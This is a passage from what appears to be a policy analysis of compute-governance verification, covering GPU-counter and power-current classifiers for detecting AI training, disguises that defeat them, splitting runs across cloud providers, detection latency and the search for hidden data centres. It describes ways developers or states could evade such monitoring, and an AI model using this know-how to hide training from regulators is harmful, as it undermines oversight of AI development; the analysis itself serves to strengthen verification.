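| Ordinary workloads left out of the training data | 97.6% |
| Left-out disguises designed without access to the classifier (average) | 95.2% |
| Left-out disguises designed with access to the classifier (two families) | 43% and 87% |
| Disguises included in the training data | 100% |

The 98.2 per cent figure covers disguised workloads as well as ordinary ones. It is high partly because the classifier had usually been trained on other runs with the same disguise. On the same test, the detection rate was 98.9 per cent and the false-alarm rate 3.1 per cent.

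A trained classifier seems necessary. Rahman and Tajdari also tried a simple rule based on the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, but 101 of 286 non-training workloads fell in the range typical of training, a false-alarm rate of 35 per cent even without any attempt at concealment.

The experiments used at most eight GPUs at a time, while a leading training run uses tens of thousands. Detection may be better at that scale, since the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training on several GPUs, where traffic between the chips provides more evidence. A bigger concern is that the operator's own software reads the counters. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a future hardware feature will prevent operators from faking the readings. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, as the company describes it, would not meet this condition.

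### Measuring the current from outside

A verifier who owns the sensor does not have to trust the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Training was recognizable mainly because the chip briefly draws less current while it updates the parameters.

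One classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models left out of its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55 per cent. Accuracy was still about 95 per cent with 1/256 as many samples, so high-speed equipment was largely unnecessary.

Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They trained a classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, but the hardest only 48 to 88 per cent of the time (a 95 per cent interval across the models). Adding a rule based on the drop in current raised this to at least 98 per cent. But they designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the detection rate without it is a better guide to how the method would handle a new disguise.

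Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The version trained on examples of disguised training caught all three runs in which training was hidden alongside inference, but it also flagged every recording of a model reading prompts, which is a normal part of inference. The version trained without those examples wrongly flagged only 2.4 per cent of the prompt-reading recordings but missed one of the three hidden runs completely. Differences in equipment may explain some of this, but a verifier who deployed either version because of its published accuracy would have been badly misled.

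Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The operator declares what the chip will run, the verifier records the current during that work, and a monitor later flags any current that looks different from the recording. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, and caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference on the test day. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, since the monitor was also in alarm almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI.

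The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. There were no false alarms during the half-hour of inference, though a test that short is statistically compatible with a rate as high as six an hour. A conventional classifier that Kimpson ran on the same half-hour raised three false alarms.

The method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left some declared work out of the data used to fit the monitor but included it in the data used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so a verifier would have had no reason to suspect a fault. Kimpson therefore recommends running known training on the chip to check that the monitor reacts, which is a small version of the planted tests discussed later. The test must closely resemble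 the hidden work, since a monitor can catch obvious training and still miss training mixed with inference.

### Why a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is high

Almost all the activity that a monitoring regime covers will be permitted, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. A classifier that assesses activity in five-minute windows makes 288 assessments a day. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, an innocent site will produce an average of 2.88 false alarms a day, or about 1,050 a year.

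A regime with 1,000 such sites would receive about 2,880 false alarms a day. If each alarm took one inspector a day to resolve, the regime would need about 2,880 inspectors on duty every day, more than twelve times Shavit's estimate for random inspections.

Most alarms would also be false when a violation did occur. If one of the 1,000 sites trained a prohibited model all day and the classifier flagged 99 per cent of its windows, that site would produce 285 alarms and the other 999 would produce about 2,877, so 9 per cent of the alarms would be real. The violating site would still stand out if false alarms were spread evenly, because a typical site would produce only three. But false alarms would probably be concentrated at certain sites, because a permitted workload that resembles training can trigger them for as long as it runs. How much a verifier gains by combining windows over time depends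 on how concentrated they are, as the section on detection latency explains.

The problem is worse if the verifier treats each chip separately. Rahman and Tajdari measured a false-alarm rate of 3.1 per cent on 30-second windows. At that rate, a single chip doing permitted work would produce about 88 false alarms a day. Even at Kimpson's rate of one every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. In practice, a verifier would have to combine evidence from many chips before raising an alarm.

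Limiting false alarms to one per site per year would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.001 per cent for five-minute windows, which is also hard to demonstrate. If a classifier raises no false alarms in n independent windows, the true rate is below 3 ÷ n with 95 per cent confidence. Demonstrating the required rate would therefore take about 315,000 windows without a false alarm, or three years of recordings from a site known to be innocent. Ten sites could supply these in under four months, but no published study of training detection has used close to this much data.

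### Runs divided among cloud providers

A developer can rent chips from more than one company. Suppose cloud providers must report any workload above 10^26 FLOP, and a developer divides a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among four of them. Each provider hosts 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, so none has to report it. The regime would miss the run even if all four providers measured their own workloads perfectly.

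Splitting up a training run can also defeat smaller reporting limits. Ansari describes an example from a game-theoretic analysis by RAND, an American research institute. Training the language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which could be split into 58 instances of 10^22 FLOP.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank transaction into smaller ones to avoid a reporting requirement. They propose that providers pool their records:

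1. Each provider verifies its customers' identities.
2. It flags any workload whose total compute, speed or internal network bandwidth exceeds a limit. For compute, this limit should be far below the legal threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP where the threshold is 10^26.
3. It reports flagged workloads to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names.
4. The central body adds up each customer's workloads that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
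5. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, inspectors investigate.

In the four-provider example, each part of the run is 50 times the flagging limit, so the central body would receive all four reports and could add them up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. To keep every part below that limit, the developer would have to split the run into more than 200 parts. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, so at least one of them would host more than 20 of those parts.

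Rahman and Tajdari think pooled reporting fails if customers can disguise training, because each provider has to recognise it first. Seferis and Fist largely avoid this problem by using a compute limit instead of relying on a fine-grained classifier. A disguise can add activity to a workload but cannot reduce the computation that training needs, so a large enough training workload will still exceed the limit. The drawback is that large inference customers exceed it too.

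Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training, and the numbers partly support them. Their method counts theoretical operations, so about 13,000 H100s rented for 90 days would reach 10^26 FLOP. The world's 20.2 million chips could supply about 1,600 customers of that size at once, if each chip is as fast as an H100. Over 18 months, the longest that Seferis and Fist expect a developer to spend on a run, about 2,100 chips would be enough, and the world's chips could supply over 9,000 such customers. Investigating that many would take a lot of work, but far less than responding to thousands of alarms a day.

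Seferis and Fist support their method by argument rather than experiment, and they identify one case in which it would fail. If the parts of a run could train almost independently, they would exchange too little data for the central body to connect them. Training methods have already cut the communication between sites by a factor of about 500, though only for models of up to a billion parameters on a few dozen accelerators. Seferis and Fist expect that even a thousandfold reduction would leave detectable traffic in a frontier run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), however, concludes that these methods make dividing a run significantly more feasible, and that detection will be difficult unless providers share information.

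The think tank CNAS (2026) noted in June that American cloud providers have no binding obligation to verify their customers or to share what they know with the government. Ansari considers customer records easy to obtain because providers already keep them for billing, but each provider's records cover only its own customers, and they leave out companies that train on their own chips.

### Test accuracy and an opponent who adapts

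A classifier's accuracy is an average over the workloads its designers chose to include. Someone planning a violation would choose the disguise most likely to succeed, so the 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's results is more relevant than the 98.2 per cent. Adding a thousand more recordings of easily recognised training would have raised the accuracy without making the hardest disguise any easier to detect.

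The detection rate also depends on whether the violator or the verifier adapted last. The fourth-round classifier caught as few as 6 per cent of disguises designed with access to it, but 100 per cent after it was retrained on them. The rates of 43 and 87 per cent, which lie between these extremes, are for a classifier trained on related disguises but not on the one in use. In a real regime, a violator who can observe or copy the classifier would have the advantage of adapting last until the verifier discovers the new disguise, which might never happen. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts to the monitor.

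Most of these tests score short recordings, while detection probability concerns a whole run, which may last for months. If each recording had an independent 43 per cent chance of being flagged, ten recordings of a disguised run would give a 99.6 per cent chance of at least one flag. But a disguise that fools the classifier in one recording will often fool it in the next for the same reason. At the extreme, the classifier could always catch 43 per cent of disguised runs and never catch the rest, however long they last. The ten-recording calculation also ignores false alarms, which accumulate over the same period.

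However, disguising a training run slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp tested each of their four disguises on four of the models and found that they cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary training of the whole model. At those rates, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need between 44,000 and 104,000 H100s instead of 32,000. This would make random inspection more effective, because a larger share of chips would be involved in the violation.

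The disguise that was hardest to detect in both studies relies on a form of training that adjusts only a small fraction of a model's parameters. Developers mostly use such training to adapt finished models, so the disguise's low detection rates may matter less for a large model trained from scratch. The next lowest detection rate in Rahman and Tajdari's tests was 59 per cent, for a disguise from the first round, when the classifier had few disguised examples to learn from.

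## Detection latency

Detection latency is the time from the start of a violation to its discovery. A regime can have a high detection rate and still find most violations too late to stop them. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) count detection time the same way in *Inspection Games over Time*, but in a compute monitoring regime "start" and "discovery" can each mean several things.

### When the clock starts and stops

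Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a developer secretly starts a 10^26 FLOP run that would take 90 days on 32,000 H100s. The chips arrive 180 days before the run starts. The run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 9. A power meter produces a signal on day 20, inspectors confirm the violation on day 50, and the authorities shut the run down on day 65.

| Clock starts when | Days to signal | Days to confirmed finding | Days to action |
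|---|---|---|---|
| The chips arrive | 200 | 230 | 245 |
| The run begins | 20 | 50 | 65 |
| The run crosses the threshold | 11 | 41 | 56 |

The latency of this one case ranges from 11 to 245 days, depending on which start and end points are used. A regulator comparing two regimes therefore has to check that both use the same ones.

Counting from the arrival of the chips measures how long the authorities had to prevent the run. This makes little sense for chips that the owner used lawfully for years before the violation. Counting from the threshold measures only the time in breach of the rules. This figure can be negative. If the signal had come on day 5, before the run crossed the threshold on day 9, the latency would have been minus four days, and the authorities might have stopped the run before it broke the limit. But the date of the crossing is an estimate. If the chips achieved half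 the assumed utilisation, the run would have crossed the threshold on day 18.

Shavit starts counting even later, at the end of the training run. The inspection scheme described in the previous section aims to catch a run within 30 days of its end, so it could take 120 days to detect a 90-day run and still count as successful. That may be fast enough to punish a developer, but it is too late to prevent the model from being trained. To catch runs before they finish, Shavit suggests setting the target at a fraction of the real threshold and sampling chips on a rolling basis. This would be more expensive, because a smaller target requires a larger sample.

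The end of the interval matters just as much. Avellar recommends that authorities investigate any suspicion and take enforcement action once they confirm a violation, and each step takes time. Baker and colleagues list ambiguous findings, attribution and enforcement as separate challenges for an international agreement. The three success criteria from Koopmanschap and Barten set no time limit, so a search that took five years to find every hidden chip would still meet the relevant criterion.

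### The delay from periodic inspections

Suppose inspectors visit a site every T days, and each visit has a probability p of exposing a run that has already begun. If the run starts at a random point between two visits, the first visit comes T/2 days later on average. Inspectors need 1/p visits on average to succeed, so after the first visit they need another 1/p − 1, each T days after the last. Therefore:

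expected delay = T/2 + T × (1/p − 1) = T × (1/p − 1/2)

With quarterly visits (T = 90) that succeed half the time (p = 0.5), the expected delay is 135 days. A 90-day run would have ended 45 days earlier. The formula assumes that inspectors can still find evidence after the run ends, as they could with the fingerprints in Shavit's scheme.

| Days between visits | Chance that a visit succeeds | Expected delay (days) | Chance that a 90-day run finishes undetected |
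|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50% | 135 | 50% |
| 90 | 90% | 55 | 10% |
| 90 | 100% | 45 | 0% |
| 30 | 50% | 45 | 12.5% |
| 30 | 90% | 18 | 0.1% |

Even perfect quarterly inspections take an average of 45 days to detect a prohibited training run. Monthly inspections that miss a run half the time have the same average, but one in eight three-month runs would still finish before anyone found it.

A developer who knows the schedule can start just after a visit instead of at a random time. This gives the developer a full T days before the next visit and raises the expected delay to T/p, or 180 days in the quarterly example. Inspectors can respond by making their visits unpredictable. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a model, originally by Diamond, in which inspectors always detect any violation at the end of the year and can make one extra visit during it. If the extra visit is always mid-year, a violator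 can go undetected for about 183 days. If inspectors randomise the date optimally, the expected time to detection is at most 365 ÷ e, or about 134 days. This result assumes that every visit detects any violation under way and that the violator chooses a start date in advance.

Random timing helps, but the delay still depends mainly on how often inspectors come. Instruments can monitor continuously, but Ansari notes that physical inspections cannot and that they take a lot of labour.

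### The rhythm of training

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a power meter outside the operator's control that would measure the supply to a whole facility or a rack of servers. The meter would detect a rhythm that training large models produces. In each training step, thousands of chips first compute and then exchange their results, which takes about 30 per cent less power. The chips stay synchronised because they all have to wait for the slowest, so the facility's total power rises and falls about once a second.

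During inference, a server keeps adding new user requests and dropping finished ones, so its power draw fluctuates irregularly.

The rhythm of training drifts, for instance when a chip overheats or the network becomes congested. This defeats simple tests that look for a single frequency. One such test detected 98 per cent of training runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59 per cent when the frequency typically wandered by 0.1 cycles per second, and 23 per cent when it wandered by 0.4. Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a method that researchers use to track submarines by sonar and to search for gravitational waves:

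1. Split a five-minute power recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how far each frequency stands out from the typical level.
3. Find the path from frame to frame that follows the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump.
4. Flag the recording if the path's average score is higher than 99 per cent of recordings of permitted work achieve.

The method finds a best path in any recording, but with inference the path only connects random peaks, so its score is low.

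When the operator hid nothing, the tracker detected every run whose frequency drifted by up to 0.4 cycles per second. It detected 96 per cent of runs at a drift of 1.5 cycles per second, the largest tested. Each figure comes from 200 recordings of training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

A fairly slow meter is enough. It has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, and the alternation between the high and low phases of each step has to reach it largely intact. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. Averaging over a full second reduced it to 32 per cent, because the two phases then mostly cancel out. Meters that filter out fast changes before taking a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second. The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped to a single chip took ten million readings a second.

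All of this evidence is simulated. Kimpson and colleagues generated the training recordings from a published model of data centre power. That model is based on measurements of real hardware, but its developers could not test it against a whole facility because such data are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues built their inference model themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate could be much higher than 1 per cent.

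The meter also detects a regular cycle, which workloads other than training can produce. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such workloads, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. Classifiers that used the tracker's score along with other features labelled each of the five as training at least 97 per cent of the time. The method also does not measure the size of a run, so it could flag permitted fine-tuning or a small training run. Inspectors therefore need to follow up an alarm from such a meter, and the time they take to confirm it adds to the detection latency.

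### Adding up the evidence

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who try to hide their training, using eight disguises at 46 settings in total. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still detected at least 95 per cent of five-minute recordings. Detection fell to 45 per cent at the hardest setting, and to 27 per cent with a later variant of the same disguise.

A run lasts far longer than a single five-minute window, so the verifier gets many more chances to catch it, but false alarms accumulate too. If one flagged window were enough for an accusation, about 94 per cent of innocent sites would be accused within a day, assuming independent windows and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate per window.

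Kimpson and colleagues avoid this with a sequential test, which combines the windows into a single measure of evidence. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains such tests as a betting game. The verifier starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets in each window that the site is training. If the site is innocent, the bets are fair, so the stake does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the stake has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. If the site is training, the stake should grow, and the verifier raises an alarm once it reaches 1,000.

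To settle each bet, the verifier compares the window's score with those of 5,000 recordings of permitted work:

p = (1 + number of permitted recordings that scored at least as high) ÷ 5,001

new stake = old stake × 1 ÷ (2√p)

A typical window from an innocent site has a p of about 0.5, which multiplies the stake by 0.71. A window that scores higher than 99 per cent of the permitted recordings has a p of about 0.01, which multiplies the stake by 5. Five such windows in a row turn a stake of 1 into 3,125, which is enough to trigger an alarm after 25 minutes. A single suspicious window in an otherwise ordinary day has little effect, because the stake soon shrinks again.

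In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15 per cent, which is compatible with the intended 0.1 per cent. But the guarantee depends on the windows being independent when the site is doing only permitted work, and a real facility might run the same misleading workload for weeks.

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated 200 one-day runs under each of the two hardest disguises. Under the disguise that left 45 per cent of windows detectable, the test flagged 68 per cent of runs within an hour, 95 per cent within three hours and all of them within six. Under the one that left 27 per cent detectable, it flagged 44 per cent within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day.

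Both disguises made training less efficient, though neither slowed the chips down. In tests on a small language model, training with the first disguise took 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. The second took 93 per cent more, or 81 per cent with retuned training settings. At 93 per cent more compute, a 90-day run would take about 174 days on the same chips and would usually overlap with two quarterly inspections instead of one. The model had only 30 million parameters, so the extra compute needed for a frontier model could be very different.

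These times also assume that the test starts when the training does. In practice, a verifier would watch a site for months before a violation, and the stake would shrink throughout. After a single day of permitted work it would typically have fallen by a factor of about 10^24, and a run that began the next day would have to make up that loss before triggering an alarm. The verifier would therefore need to restart the test regularly. With a new test every day at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a regime with 1,000 sites would get about one false alarm a day. That seems manageable, and is far fewer than the 2,880 a day from a classifier that treats each window separately. However, with daily restarts, a run that begins in the evening might not be flagged until the following day.

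### Runs that never trigger an alarm

Under the harder disguise, 26 of the 200 runs were still undetected after a day. For 25 of them, the stake does not grow on average even though the site is training, so the test would not flag them however long it ran.

The 25 runs that the test missed have no detection time, so an average over detected runs leaves them out. The reported percentages imply that the test took less than six hours on average to flag the 174 runs it did detect. A regulator could therefore report an average latency of under six hours while one run in eight escaped detection entirely. If each of the 25 missed runs lasted 90 days and was assigned a latency of 90 days, the average over all 200 runs would be more than 11 days. Even that average is too low, because those runs would still be undetected on day 90.

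The average latency among detected cases can also improve when detection gets worse. If the verifier had stopped watching after an hour, the test would have caught only 44 per cent of the runs, with an average latency of less than an hour.

Under periodic inspections, the average latency of detected runs does not show how many runs go undetected. Suppose a 90-day run leaves no evidence once it has ended, so a quarterly inspector has one chance to find it. That visit is equally likely to fall on any day of the run, so detected runs have an average latency of 45 days, whether visits succeed 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent.

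A better measure is the share of runs still undetected after a given time:

share undetected at time t = runs not yet detected by time t ÷ all runs

For the harder disguise, the share of runs still undetected is 56 per cent after an hour, 25 per cent after six hours and 13 per cent after a day. It barely falls after that, because almost all the remaining runs are ones the test cannot catch. A regulator could plot this share over time to see how quickly the regime finds the runs it can find and how many it is likely to miss permanently. The time by which half of all runs have been detected, here between one and six hours, is a reasonable single-number summary if the regulator also publishes the level at which the curve flattens out.

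As with detection probability, the total number of runs has to come from simulations or planted tests, not from enforcement records.

### Run length and response time

A latency of 30 days would be good for a nine-month training run but useless for a week-long one. Longer runs give a regime more time to find them, and Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because developers who train for longer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. The trend would reach that limit in about 2027.

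A training run can break a compute limit long before it ends. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training its language model took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and would fit into about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. At that pace, the run would break the limit in the strictest of the proposed agreements, which bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, after about 13 days.

Larger sites also reach a given threshold sooner. At 40 per cent utilisation, the rate *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes for large runs, a site with 100,000 H100s needs 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The largest known data centre, which has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, could reach that threshold in less than two days. A single latency target for all sites would therefore be too strict for some or too lax for others.

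Whether a regime should aim for a low average detection time or a fixed deadline depends on how the harm grows with time. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, assume that the inspector's loss rises in proportion to the delay, so finding one run after 10 days and another after 110 is as good as finding both after 60. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) analyses inspections with a "critical time", the longest delay that still lets an agreement achieve its objectives. If the critical time is 90 days, finding both runs after 60 days is better. Nuclear inspectors use such deadlines, and a deadline also seems better suited to a ban on training, since a finished model is easy to copy and hard to take back.

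For an agreement between rival states, the deadline also depends on how long the other side needs to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause frontier AI development while one is six months ahead. If the country that is behind secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before it loses its lead:

detection delay + time to restart < time the rival needs to catch up

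If the rival starts a secret programme at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. That is longer than the six-month gap because, in the model, the rival makes much of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts after one year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. A standard of detection within a year would be adequate at first, but if the rival cheated in month 12 and the leader found out ten months later, the rival would already have been ahead for more than a month.

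A monitoring regime can deter violations even if it would usually fail to catch them in time. With the payoffs that Gan assumes, a 32 per cent chance of detection within the first 12-month window makes cheating unattractive, so the average time to a finding could be as long as 31 months. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that to 10 per cent would require an average time to a finding of about 5.2 months at the start of the pause and 2.5 months after two years. The scenario is illustrative, and Gan acknowledges having no evidence to guide some of the payoffs. A more robust conclusion is that the latency target has to get stricter as the world's stock of chips grows.

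A regulator can work backwards from the deadline to find how quickly its instruments must detect a violation. For example, a site with 100,000 H100s would reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If inspectors need 10 days to confirm a violation and the authorities need 5 to shut the site down, the first signal has to come within 14 days. Quarterly inspections that succeed half the time would detect the violation in time in only 8 per cent of cases. The power meter would do so in most cases, if it works as well in real facilities as in simulations.

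At a site with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the same 15 days for confirmation and shutdown would be far too long, even if the signal were instant. Authorities would have to approve large runs there in advance, or have inspectors and meters in place before the first run begins. They would have time to prepare, since Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

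## Finding clusters outside the regime

Power meters and inspections only work at known sites. To find an undeclared cluster, analysts have to look for outside traces of it, such as its cooling equipment, electricity use, purchases and staff. Smaller clusters leave fainter traces, so the probability of detection depends heavily on size.

### Traces of an undeclared cluster

Accelerators turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The cooling equipment that removes this heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this equipment the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. It also helps analysts estimate a site's size. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a directory entry from September 2026, puts a Google site in Nebraska at 237 MW and about 199,000 H100-equivalents, partly by estimating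 power from the cooling equipment.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search for data centres that starts from news, satellite images and earlier research, then uses permits and company disclosures to fill in the details. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres will be too obscure to find, and that the many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. At roughly one kilowatt per H100, a 100 MW site holds enough chips for three simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

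Electricity records offer a second way to search, because a data centre draws almost constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much more by day. But smelters, chemical plants, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also draw constant power, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. Analysts also need the utility's cooperation, which in a rival state probably requires the government's. Vibration and noise sensors can pick up cooling machinery, even underground, but only from nearby, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

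Purchases leave records too. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), published by the non-profit C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to their likely users in China. It found that universities had acquired some of the chips and that others had passed through Southeast Asia. It also mapped the owners of a $4.6 billion chip importer. This is good evidence that outsiders can find hardware that someone was not supposed to have. But a record of who bought a chip does not necessarily show which building it is in or what it is being used for.

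Finally, the people who install and maintain the chips could reveal a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues discuss whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. They consider these the most readily available methods because all three need little new technology, but they rate the effectiveness of each as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and interviews depend on whether the accomplices can lie without being caught.

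Baker and colleagues, who want methods that work against a state determined to hide its violations, class satellite images as a less robust supplement. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on satellites more than on any other method, but they assume in their main estimates that nobody is hiding anything.

### Detectability by size

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what each method could detect at several facility sizes. The table combines their figures on cooling equipment, which come from a US government survey of commercial buildings, with data centre counts that Pilz and Heim published in 2023.

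| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with similar equipment | Data centres worldwide above this power | Detectable if not concealed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of those up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% have central chillers | 1,325 to 30,000 | Poorly |
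| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% | 10,000 to 30,000 | Hardly at all by physical signs |

A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but gives off 10 MW of heat. Its tall arrays of cooling towers look out of place because they normally serve much larger buildings. A cluster of 1,000 H100s is harder to spot this way because it can use the same chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

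The survey figures support this argument less than they seem to. Cooling towers at smaller buildings and central chillers each have a 3 per cent share, yet Koopmanschap and Barten treat the cooling towers as suspicious and the chillers as unremarkable. In a country with a million commercial buildings, either feature would give analysts tens of thousands of candidates. The 10 MW site is conspicuous because it has so much cooling equipment for the size of its building, and the survey doesn't measure that ratio directly.

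The number of candidates also determines whether inspectors can follow up. If a visit takes one team a week, 27 teams could visit 1,325 sites in a year, while 30,000 sites would need about 600 teams. At 0.1 MW, the candidates include millions of American businesses that use similar amounts of electricity, too many for any inspectorate to visit.

Combining independent methods helps to find clusters, but less so for small ones. If satellites, electricity records and informants each had a 60 per cent chance of revealing a cluster, the chance that at least one did would be 94 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, that chance would be 27 per cent. A smaller site has less cooling equipment, a less unusual electricity bill and fewer employees, so all three methods are less likely to reveal it.

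Concealment makes detection harder at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the probability of finding a concealed site, but they conclude that nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A facility at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. This is a serious gap, since 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. They caution that their treatment of concealment is very uncertain and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public literature describes.

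### The evidence for the 10 MW limit

The claim that satellites can find sites above 10 MW rests on a single piece of open research, a satellite image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

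This is thin evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites above 10 MW were in the sample, and a perfect score means little without that number. At 95 per cent confidence, finding 10 out of 10 would show only that the true detection rate is at least 74 per cent, while finding 100 out of 100 would show that it is at least 97 per cent. The four misses are also weak evidence that the classifier does poorly on small sites, because a classifier that finds half of them would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time.

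The limit is also imprecise. The largest site that the classifier missed had a capacity of 3.2 MW, and the sample contained no sites between that and 10 MW, so detection might start to fail anywhere in that range. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,200 H100s, or 3.2 MW, the same capacity as the largest missed site. A year-long run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 7,900 H100s, or 7.9 MW, which is in the untested range.

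Koopmanschap and Barten give no false-alarm rate either. The rate would matter in a search of a whole country, since a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of a million buildings would send inspectors to 1,000 of them needlessly. A test on known data centres is also weak evidence of how well the method would find deliberately hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis, but argue that it is enough to show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, though not to establish the smallest detectable size. That seems right, but showing that detection is possible does not give a regulator a detection probability it could publish.

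### The bound from production records

Analysts can use production records to put an upper limit on total hidden capacity, regardless of how it appears in overhead imagery. If they know how many chips manufacturers have made and can account for most of them, no hidden cluster can be larger than the remainder. Koopmanschap and Barten derive a rough upper bound of about a million chips from Epoch AI's ownership figures.

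The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The production total is right, since even a small error in it would change the remainder considerably.
- Analysts can trace most of the chips that still have no identified owner. Until they do, the records only support a bound of 4.5 million.
- A chip with a known owner is not in a hidden cluster. If owners had moved just 1 per cent of their 15.7 million traced chips to undeclared sites, the hidden total would rise by 157,000.
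- Only AI accelerators matter. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis.

I find the third hardest to accept for an agreement between states.

Analysts have traced far more chips to owners than to locations. Knowing that a government or its companies own some chips gives little reassurance if that government is suspected of cheating. Smuggling also makes ownership records less useful, because the owner on record may no longer have the chip.

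Even if the bound is right, it is loose. A million H100s in one place would draw about 1,000 MW, and a site that size would be very hard to hide. Production records are more useful when combined with satellites. If satellites could rule out any hidden site above 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the records limited the hidden total to a million, there could still be up to 100 hidden sites just below the satellite limit.

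The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its scenario *AI 2040* describes a future agreement between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most chips are in giant data centres that would be hard to hide, and the two countries would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The missing 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips would be 303,000, enough for nine simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP. The scenario's agreement begins in the late 2020s, when the same percentage would probably be many more chips. The group accepts this gap because it calculates that a secret project with so little compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026)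 writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

### Training spread over many small sites

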